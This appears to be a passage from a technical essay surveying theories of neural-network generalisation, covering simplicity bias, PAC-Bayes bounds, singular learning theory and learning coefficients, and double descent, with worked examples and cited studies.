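PAC-Bayes theory can make part of this reply precise. The prior is the distribution of functions that random weights produce, and the posterior is that distribution restricted to functions that make no training mistakes. Guess-and-check samples from this posterior. If random weights fit all the training data with probability $p$, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is exactly $\ln(1/p)$. With 50,000 examples and $p=2^{-10{,}000}$, the average true error of a random fit is at most about 0.26. There may still be many fits that generalise badly, but they must be a minority by volume.

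This derives generalisation from a property of the architecture and the data, without compressing a trained network first. But nobody knows $p$ for a large network and real photographs, and the result concerns random fits rather than the networks SGD finds. Peleg and Hein compared the two and showed that the difference matters. Wilson accepts that the optimiser can improve generalisation, and claims only that its biases aren't necessary for reasonable results.

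He also calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward compressible functions. Requential coding gives better evidence that they are, but it measures the bias without deriving it. Completing the argument would require a theorem showing that training a given architecture on data with some stated property yields a network with a short description. For now, researchers have to train a network to find out how far it can be compressed.

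## Simplicity as an explanation, and the step that lacks a theorem

The most common explanation of benign interpolation appeals to simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues find versions of it in work by Belkin, Wilson and others, all of which make three claims:

1. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, and training favours some of them.
2. The functions that training favours are simple.
3. Simple functions generalise well.

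Theorists have proved that training favours certain functions in linear models, and experiments on small networks support the claim that the favoured functions are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the claim that simple functions generalise, which they think the other accounts assume without argument.

### Gradient descent and the smallest weights

In linear regression, where the prediction is $w\cdot x$, many weight vectors $w$ can fit the data exactly if there are more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that SGD reaches the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution, if it starts from zero.

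The proof takes only a few lines. The squared error on example $i$ is $(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$, and its gradient is $2(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$, which is a multiple of the input $x_i$. Every update therefore adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they always have the form

$$w=a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n$$

Suppose training reaches an exact fit $w$ of this form, and let $w+v$ be any other exact fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so $v\cdot x_i=0$ for all $i$. This makes $v$ perpendicular to every training input, and so also to $w$. By Pythagoras,

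$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2$$

and every other exact fit is longer than $w$.

For example, suppose the training data is a single point with inputs (1, 2) and correct output 5. The weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit it. Every update moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so training from zero ends at (1, 2), the shorter of the two, with length 2.2 rather than 5. Training from (4, −2) ends at (5, 0), so the result depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm.

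Kernel machines behave like linear regression on a much larger set of features, so the same argument applies to them. Their norm roughly measures how smooth a function is. Belkin proposes that a method should pick the smoothest function that fits the data, and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor", the maxim of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe work by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin on how such a solution can fit noise and still predict well. In the linear problems this work covers, the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and hardly changes the output on other inputs. The minimum-norm proof doesn't carry over to networks with several layers, because their updates aren't sums of training inputs.

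### Random weights mostly give simple functions

Evidence about deep networks comes from choosing their weights at random instead of training them. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) does this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so 128 bits specify each function, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, functions. The network can express almost all of them.

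They sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion samples would almost certainly not produce the same one twice. But the formula fitted to their counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, the formula implies probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion samples can directly confirm only about ten of those orders.

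The common functions were also simple. The ideal measure of complexity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a function's 128-bit string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure.

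There is a general reason to expect this. A common function has a short description, such as "the twelfth most frequent function of this architecture", provided that the architecture itself is easy to describe. A result from algorithmic information theory makes this precise:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the approximate complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. The inequality implies that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones must be simple. The evidence that some functions are much more common comes from the experiment, not from the inequality.

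### How strong the preference must be

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a mild preference for simplicity is not enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and the network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

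Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the preference for simple functions, using the same kind of 128-bit functions. Their networks had ten layers of tanh units, which apply an S-shaped curve. In such networks, the preference weakens as the random starting weights get larger. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the preference roughly offset the greater number of complex functions. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them.

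They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, they discarded every learned function above a chosen level of complexity, to imitate the classical remedy of restricting the class of functions. The random learner did best when the limit matched the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose above that level. Raising the limit past the same level made little difference to the network with the stronger preference for simplicity. In this setting at least, a strong preference can replace a restriction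 on the class, as Wilson claims soft inductive biases can in general.

Peleg and Hein found that larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so the larger weights might have harmed generalisation in some other way. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the results fairly well without running SGD. A function with error $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. They calculated this probability for the best functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the probability that random weights produce that level. The product matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found, for both kinds of network.

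On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and extra layers also raised the test error, but those problems were too big for the same calculation. The earlier comparisons of SGD with random fits are a further reason for caution, since SGD often did much better. Mingard and colleagues try to explain why large networks generalise at all, which they distinguish from the question of what makes some generalise better than others.

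### The preference depends on the architecture

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured, among other things, how rapidly a network's output oscillates as its input changes. ReLU networks gave slowly varying functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler, while multiplying internal values together made them more complex. Width had no effect.

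They also built a network that favours no frequency. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it was useless in practice. Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check results also disappeared when this network replaced the ordinary one. Random fits therefore seem to generalise only if the architecture has a suitable preference, a condition that the volume hypothesis omits.

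A preference for slowly varying functions also doesn't suit some tasks. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label switches more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in every version but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier that controls how complex the networks' functions tend to be.

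A very short program can compute these labels, so they are simple by Kolmogorov's measure. The same is true of parities, which gradient descent can't learn efficiently. ReLU networks favour functions that vary slowly, and a function can have a short program without varying slowly. An explanation therefore has a gap if "simple" means slowly varying when it describes what networks favour, but means having a short program when it describes the world. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* suggests that the right measure for networks is circuit size, the number of elementary operations needed to compute the function, rather than Kolmogorov complexity.

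The experiments mostly used small networks, but the effect also appears in transformers. An untrained GPT-2 generated fairly simple sequences of tokens, and changing the activation function (the fixed function that each unit applies) made the sequences simpler or more complex, much as it did in the small networks.

### Simple classes and simple functions

Classical theorems connect simplicity with generalisation, but they concern the capacity of a class of functions. The newer explanations concern individual functions, such as the one with the smallest norm or the shortest program. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the connection doesn't carry over to individual functions, because a class can have high capacity even if its members look simple, and low capacity even if they are complex.

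The one-parameter classifiers mentioned earlier, which label $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$, show how simple-looking members can form a class with infinite VC dimension. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose we want the labels −, + and −. Setting $a=1011\pi$ gives the angles

$$101.1\pi,\qquad 10.11\pi,\qquad 1.011\pi$$

Subtracting multiples of $2\pi$ doesn't change a sine, so these angles are equivalent to $1.1\pi$, $0.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$, whose sines are negative, positive and negative. The digits of 1011 store the labels. The tens digit is 1 because the first label is −, the hundreds digit is 0 because the second is +, and the thousands digit is 1 because the third is −. The same recipe works for any number of points with any labels, if the points continue the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001.

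For 50,000 points, $a$ would need about 50,000 digits. Even the claim that the classifiers in this class are simple therefore holds only if we count parameters rather than digits.

The opposite case is a class of a thousand labelling rules chosen completely at random before seeing any data. Almost certainly none of them has a short description. But because the class has only a thousand members, the counting bound limits the gap to about one percentage point for all of them, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

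Functions with short descriptions form a small class, since fewer than $2^{k+1}$ functions have descriptions of at most $k$ bits. But the guarantee comes from the size of the class, so any other set of the same size, chosen in advance, would have the same guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to such arguments.

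The classical advice to use a small class therefore doesn't assume that the world is simple, because if the class contained no good function, a high training error would probably reveal that. In benign interpolation, every candidate has a training error of zero, so something else has to justify choosing the simplest one. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the word "simplicity" makes "an unargued and substantive assumption" look like an application of Occam's razor.

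### Simple in which language?

The simplicity of an individual function also depends on how one describes it. In the linear regression example, suppose the second input is a distance of 2 metres. In kilometres, its value is 0.002, and the minimum-norm weights change from (1, 2) to about (5, 0.01). For a new case with inputs (1, 0), the prediction rises from 1 to about 5, although only the units have changed. Anyone who claims that minimum-norm solutions generalise must therefore also specify the units of the inputs.

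Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. An interpreter can translate programs from one language to another, so changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most the interpreter's length. This hardly matters for very long strings, but the interpreter may be longer than a 128-bit string. For any one function, one could also design a language in which its program is a single bit.

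Defenders of simplicity as an explanation sometimes appeal to Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) examines two standard replies to the method's critics. Some critics object that the choice of programming language is arbitrary, and defenders reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate. Others object that the method can't be computed, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. But different approximations don't always converge, so someone who relies on them can't also use convergence to answer the objection about the choice of language.

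This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a universal justification of simplicity. It is less serious for someone explaining how a particular network behaves, because the architecture fixes a language, but they still have to show that the target is simple in that language.

### Theorems that assume a simple target

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove a theorem that a defender could offer to fill the gap. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and show that any program in it can be turned into a ReLU network with a short description. Their learning rule picks the network with the shortest description among those that fit the data. If a program with $L$ statements and $V$ variables produced the labels, and no variable exceeds $B$, the rule has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with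 probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of examples reaches a constant times

$$\frac{L^3V^2\ln B+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

One of their examples is recognising prime numbers up to $N$. The rule isn't given the definition of a prime, and its error is at most of order $(\ln N)/n$. About 5% of the numbers up to a billion are prime, so always answering "not prime" is already 95% accurate. The rule beats this once $n$ is well above a constant times $(\ln N)^2$, where $(\ln N)^2$ is about 430 and the constant reflects the length of the program.

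The theorem connects the simplicity of the chosen function with generalisation, so Sterkenburg and colleagues' statement that they know of no such theorem may be too strong. But the proof works by counting the networks with short descriptions, so this is again a result about a small class. It also assumes that a short program produced the labels. The assumption is at least explicit, but it is the one the critics wanted someone to defend. A further limitation is that SGD isn't known to find the shortest network.

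Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, avoid the search for the shortest network by choosing at random among all weights that fit the data. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. A wider network computes the same function if it contains a copy of the teacher and the connections out of every other unit are zero. The weights into those other units can then take any values, so a great many settings give the same simple function. If a random network matches the teacher with probability $p$, a random fit has an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

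$$n=\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Suppose there are ten inputs, the teacher has two hidden layers of ten units, and the trained network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with four possible values per weight. For networks in which each unit also has an adjustable multiplier, their formula then requires about 58,500 examples for a 10% error, at 95% confidence. Counting every function of the wide network would require about 14 million.

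The experiments with random weights showed a preference for simple functions, and this theorem derives that preference from the architecture. It requires only that a narrow teacher exists, so nobody has to compress the trained network, as they would for a compression bound. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that the 30% error of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet would fit their bound if a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer (about 241,000 weights) could produce the labels. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, and the theorem applies to random fits, not to the fits SGD finds.

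Noisy labels are harder to handle, because the shortest program that fits them has to contain a list of the exceptions as well as the rule. If 10% of two-way labels are wrong at random, the list takes about 0.47 bits per training example, so the description grows in proportion to the data. The counting bound on the error of a perfect fit then stays at about 33% however many examples there are. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) proves that a tighter bound wouldn't remove the problem. Choosing the shortest program that fits noisy data is "tempered" rather than benign, so the error remains above the best possible, though the predictions aren't worthless. Chatterjee and Sudijono also obtain only a tempered guarantee for networks with corrupted labels. So even when the underlying rule is simple, choosing the simplest perfect fit doesn't by itself explain near-optimal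 predictions from noisy data.

### Where the simplicity might come from

One defense of the missing assumption is that the world is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect real-world functions to have low complexity because they are structured, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks on scientific problems reveals something deep about nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a general claim is hard to believe. They add that an explanation needs to derive the success of networks from the simplicity of the world, whereas this argument infers the simplicity from the success.

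An independent measure of simplicity would avoid this circle. Goldblum and colleagues argue that highly complex data are extremely rare in practice, and that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning when the data have low complexity. But they used a trained network to compress the CIFAR-10 labels, so their measure of simplicity depended on how well a network had learned. That compression doesn't explain why networks, rather than some other method, are good at finding the pattern.

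The simplicity might instead come from how people select and tidy their data, at least for curated image collections. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' account, an image network still has to find the patterns itself, because it receives only raw colour values, not patterns that researchers inserted by hand. It can find them because it can try out a very large number of patterns.

The most modest option is to claim only that simple functions generalise in particular domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of Batterman and Woodward, who argue in a 2025 paper that natural images have characteristic correlations and power-law statistics that deep networks are well suited to exploit. It isn't clear that this structure amounts to simplicity.

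Experiments support the restriction to domains. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned the activation function from data. They represented it as a line with about 50 adjustable points, trained networks with it, and then adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the learned function would work in later training runs.

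The process gained very little over ReLUs in classifying the images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. When it started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that engineers already use widely. The result changed when the networks had to output the category as a number, such as 7.0 for a picture of a seven. Accuracy fell, and activation functions learned from scratch clearly helped by producing more complex functions. The best degree of simplicity therefore depended on how the researchers posed the task, even for the same images.

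On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets. Teney and colleagues accept an argument from algorithmic information theory that simplicity is a good assumption on average, but point out that it needn't be the best for a particular task.

A defender can answer that these results concern how to improve networks that already generalise. Some preference for simplicity may still explain why networks generalise at all, since Mingard and colleagues' random learner, which had no such preference, did no better than chance. This reply is fair for the tabular data, where ordinary networks did worse than trees but were still useful. It doesn't cover the remainder tasks, where ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Sterkenburg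 and colleagues call the move to particular domains a retreat because it gives up a general principle comparable to the classical ones. But the move is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which require an assumption about the data that can be false.

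## Singular learning theory

Random weights tend to give simple functions, at least partly because many settings of the weights compute the same simple function. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, turns this idea into a formula for how well a Bayesian learner generalises. Such a learner starts from a prior probability distribution over all weights and makes weights more probable the better they predict the training data. It then predicts by averaging over the resulting posterior distribution, rather than using a single set of weights.

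### When many weights give the same function

Classical statistics assumes that a single setting of the weights fits best and that the loss rises in every direction from it. Near that point, the loss is approximately quadratic, like the bottom of a bowl. A model is singular if this approximation fails somewhere, usually because different weights compute the same function.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant, its expected squared error is

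$$K(a,b)=a^2b^2$$

which is the example that Levine (2026) uses in *Math for AI safety*. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. At the centre of the cross, every second derivative is zero. The quadratic approximation there is a flat plane, although the loss does rise when both weights move away from zero. Classical formulas divide by the determinant of the second derivatives, so they break down everywhere on the cross.

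The cross also has more near-perfect settings than the bowl $a^2+b^2$. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below one millionth for about 0.8% of settings with the cross and about 0.00008% with the bowl, a share ten thousand times smaller.

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For smooth enough models, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

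$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is its multiplicity. A bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, whereas the cross has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. Roughly, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, one in which it rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that never affects the loss adds nothing.

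In a network, $\lambda$ can be far below half the number of weights. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. An unneeded unit with 3,072 incoming weights and one outgoing weight therefore adds 3,073 weights to the network but at most 1/2 to $\lambda$.

The learning coefficient also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness. Rescaling the weights of their one-unit network makes the minimum sharper but leaves the coefficient at 1/2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the coefficient unchanged.

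### The free-energy formula

To compare solutions, Watanabe calculates the free energy of a region $W$ of weight space:

$$F_n(W)=-\ln\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here $\varphi$ is the prior density and $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, in nats. The lower a region's free energy, the more posterior probability it has. Watanabe proved that, as $n$ grows,

$$F_n(W)\approx nL+\lambda\ln n$$

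where $L$ is the training loss at the best weights in the region and $\lambda$ is the region's own learning coefficient. The formula omits a term $-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ and a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows.

The second term comes from the volume law. A setting whose average loss exceeds the best by much more than $1/n$ has a total loss several nats higher, which makes it far less probable. Most of the posterior therefore lies on settings within about $1/n$ of the best, and their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of that volume is $\lambda\ln n$ plus a constant.

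If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is approximately $\lambda/n$. This error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the learner's averaged prediction, not the fraction of predictions that are wrong. A regular model with a million weights has $\lambda=500{,}000$, so its predicted error after 50,000 examples is 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among ten categories has an error of at most 2.3 nats. If $\lambda$ were 500 instead, the predicted error would be 0.01 nats, however many weights the model had.

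### When the more accurate solution takes over

Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 lower than solution A's, but its learning coefficient is 40 higher. B has the lower free energy once $0.001n$ exceeds $40\ln n$.

| Training examples | B's advantage in loss, $0.001n$ | B's cost in complexity, $40\ln n$ | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 368 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 461 | A |
| 527,000 | 527 | 527 | neither |
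| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 553 | B |

The posterior favors the simpler solution until the learner has seen about 530,000 examples. The shift to the other solution is abrupt because posterior probability depends exponentially on free energy. Around that point, the simpler solution's share of the probability falls from 99% to 1% over about 10,000 examples.

If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ is favored whenever $n$ is large. Watanabe calls this preference internal model selection, and *Patterning* (2026) builds on it to choose training data.

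Networks also change suddenly during training, as in grokking. The formula does not directly explain these changes as jumps from one region to another, because $n$ is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the connection as an analogy in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They cite experiments by Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their inputs. In those experiments, both Bayesian inference and SGD jumped between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated learning coefficient jumped too.

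### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have worked out $\lambda$ exactly for some models, including deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula doesn't directly apply. For larger networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around the trained weights $w^*$:

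$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The expectation is over weights drawn at random near $w^*$, with low-loss weights more likely. The number $\beta$ sets how much more likely they are, and a separate penalty keeps the draws close to $w^*$. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the average of $n\beta w^2$ over the draws is 1/2, the correct coefficient, if the penalty is weak. In practice, the draws come from gradient descent with added noise.

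Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour.

- Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow the current one.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use the position of each token.
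- Up to step 17,000, over two stages, it formed a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same continuation will follow.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change.

In a second transformer, trained on regression problems, the estimate also marked changes in behaviour, while statistics based on the Hessian showed no such clear boundaries. The estimate fell during some stages of both runs, whereas the transitions in the worked example all raise $\lambda$ in exchange for lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues consider the falls an open problem, and they haven't shown that changes in $\lambda$ cause the changes in behaviour.

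Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the estimates to Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They proved that $\lambda\ln n$ is also the leading part of the extra length needed to describe a model and its data, which connects the coefficient to description-length bounds. They then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimates tolerated less rounding, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training ($R^2$ of at least 0.98 for the points they fitted). But the estimates and the precision the weights needed both generally rose during training, which makes the correlation weaker evidence of a direct link between them.

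The estimates were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic for networks this large. By their formula, keeping the loss within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Taken literally, a coefficient of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5 would mean that a whole language model fits in 500 bits. The estimates also change with $\beta$, and the theoretically recommended value, $1/\ln n$, didn't give stable results. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only within one model, with fixed settings.

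Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified part of the problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which used 154 training checkpoints to study how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer measuring the trained solution. A penalty strong enough to prevent this gave results that reflected only the prior.

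They therefore kept the draws where the predictions barely changed and measured each of the model's 144 components separately. Within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. At one typical setting, the next correction was about 0.03% of it. The estimate also didn't settle on a value. It rose about fifteenfold when they raised the setting that controls how weak a curvature still counts by a factor of 100, because there was no clear gap between directions that mattered and directions that didn't.

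The estimates were still somewhat informative. When Ji and colleagues tested the model on artificial bracket strings, removing components with higher estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The estimates can therefore help locate change inside a network, but nobody has shown that they approximate the $\lambda$ in Watanabe's theorem for a large language model.

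### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Even an exact value of $\lambda$ would describe a Bayesian learner, and SGD doesn't have to end at the weights that are most probable under the posterior. Guess-and-check, which samples from a Bayesian posterior, did much worse than SGD with standard starting weights, so the difference can matter.

SGD might still favour singular solutions for reasons specific to SGD. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with random noise after it has reached zero loss. In one case of his two-weight example, the loss is $a^4b^2$, and the learning coefficient is 1/4 along the line $a=0$ and 1/2 along the line $b=0$ away from the origin.

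Suppose training starts on the line $b=0$. Noise keeps pushing $b$ slightly away from zero, and the loss pushes it back. The valley of low loss is about $1/a^2$ wide, so it widens as $a$ shrinks. The noise therefore tends to carry the weights towards the line $a=0$, and this pull grows without limit as they get closer. Once they reach that line, they stay on it. Both lines have zero loss, so the weights move to the more singular solution without reducing the loss.

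Larsson derives a candidate description of this movement for any loss that is analytic (a strong form of smoothness), but leaves open whether the actual process converges to it. He also assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in SGD, and the smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks. His result concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's $\lambda$ comes from the loss over the whole distribution.

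Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD eventually samples from a modified posterior that accounts for which weights it can reach. Reachability also matters in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026). Its Bayesian theory agrees with networks trained by Adam, a common variant of SGD, but only because the training procedure filters out runs that got stuck at poor minima, which can't happen to a Bayesian learner.

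In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of singular learning theory conceded that it doesn't explain why SGD generalises. The defender still expected that comparing the posterior probabilities of regions would predict much of where SGD goes, but said this work remains to be done.

### Do the leading terms dominate?

Another commenter doubted that the theory describes even Bayesian learning in heavily overparameterised networks. The formula becomes accurate as the number of examples grows, but these networks generalise from fewer examples than they have weights. The commenter guessed that the networks usually start to generalise before the omitted terms become smaller than the leading ones.

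In the worked example, A's advantage over B peaks at about 384 nats, at around 40,000 examples. If the omitted terms favoured B by 400 nats, B would have the advantage at every sample size and the transition would never happen. In a network with a million weights, 400 nats is only 0.0004 nats per weight.

The defender replied that the theory also covers finite data and that, surprisingly, the shape of the average loss governs what happens with finite samples, as many examples in Watanabe's textbooks show. Physicists and statisticians routinely use similar expansions, and in the defender's view only experiments can show when one is accurate enough. The other commenter answered that one can also estimate the omitted terms or calculate them in special cases, but admitted that the argument against the theory wasn't definitive.

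Networks that learn modular addition may be a special case. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* lists them among the examples where it considers singular learning theory (SLT) to fail even for Bayesian learning.

The critic also raised the case of a learner that keeps all weights that label every training example correctly. A small change to the weights usually leaves all the labels correct, so the perfect fits fill solid regions of weight space. Their volume doesn't shrink as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so $\lambda$ is zero for both simple and memorising solutions. Which kind the learner favours then depends on the size of each region, which is part of the bounded remainder in the free-energy formula. The PAC-Bayes bound for random fits handles this case better because it uses that volume directly.

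### Possible generalisation and actual generalisation

Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory at the research organisation Timaeus, thinks classical learning theory focuses on the wrong quantity. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), he compares it to classical mechanics, which could account for work but not for heat until physicists replaced energy with free energy. Classical learning theory considers how low the loss can go and adds a penalty for the number of weights, so it predicts that a network with a billion weights will overfit. Hoogland would instead study how loss trades off against degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights without changing the loss.

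Hoogland is right that counting weights is misleading, as the example of the unneeded hidden unit shows. But the criticism doesn't apply to all of the older theory. Description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds also avoid a penalty for the number of weights, and they hold for any number of examples. He acknowledges that using Bayesian learning as a model of SGD leaves a gap.

Closing that gap would still leave the explanation incomplete. The formula $\lambda/n$ predicts good generalisation when $\lambda$ is small, but the theorem doesn't show that $\lambda$ is small for a real network trained on photographs. The defender in the 2026 discussion also accepted this, saying that the theory shows how very large models can generalise, which isn't enough to explain why they do. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains generalisation at all.

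Singularity alone doesn't explain deep learning's success. Sine and ReLU networks are both singular because an unused unit's incoming weights can change without affecting the output. But in Teney and colleagues' experiments, random weights gave much more complex functions in deep sine networks than in ReLU ones. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Hoogland and colleagues' paper, told a critic that researchers don't understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes data "natural". He maintained that the theory still reduces the problem in a nontrivial way by identifying the quantity that someone would have to show is small.

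## Theories of the training process: solvable models, limits and empirical laws

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, and it is unclear how its conclusions carry over to SGD. Simon and colleagues start from the training process instead. They call their programme learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that calculate how forces move objects. In this analogy, the gradient is the force and the weights are the objects it moves.

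The programme also has a different standard of success from statistical learning theory. A generalisation bound must hold in the worst case, so it is often far above the measured error. Simon and colleagues want formulas that closely predict the typical outcome of an experiment, even without a guarantee for unusual cases. They also concentrate on coarse quantities, such as the loss or the overall curvature, much as the gas laws relate pressure to temperature without following individual molecules. They expect the theory to fail for some small or hand-built networks, and accept those failures in exchange for a simple account of large ones.

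Their case that such a theory is possible rests largely on simplified models that theorists can solve, limits in which networks become infinitely large, and measured regularities that still lack a full explanation. Only some of this work concerns generalisation.

### Double descent

The textbook curve of test error against capacity is U-shaped. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the U can be the left part of a longer curve, which they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the size where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again, typically below the lowest point of the U.

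In one experiment, they trained only the output weights of a network on 10,000 MNIST digits, leaving the hidden units' weights at their random starting values. When several settings fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. The error peaked at 10,000 hidden units, where the classifier was useless, and fell sharply as more units were added. A kernel machine equivalent to infinitely many units beat every finite network. They found a similar curve for an ordinary network with one trained hidden layer. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units.

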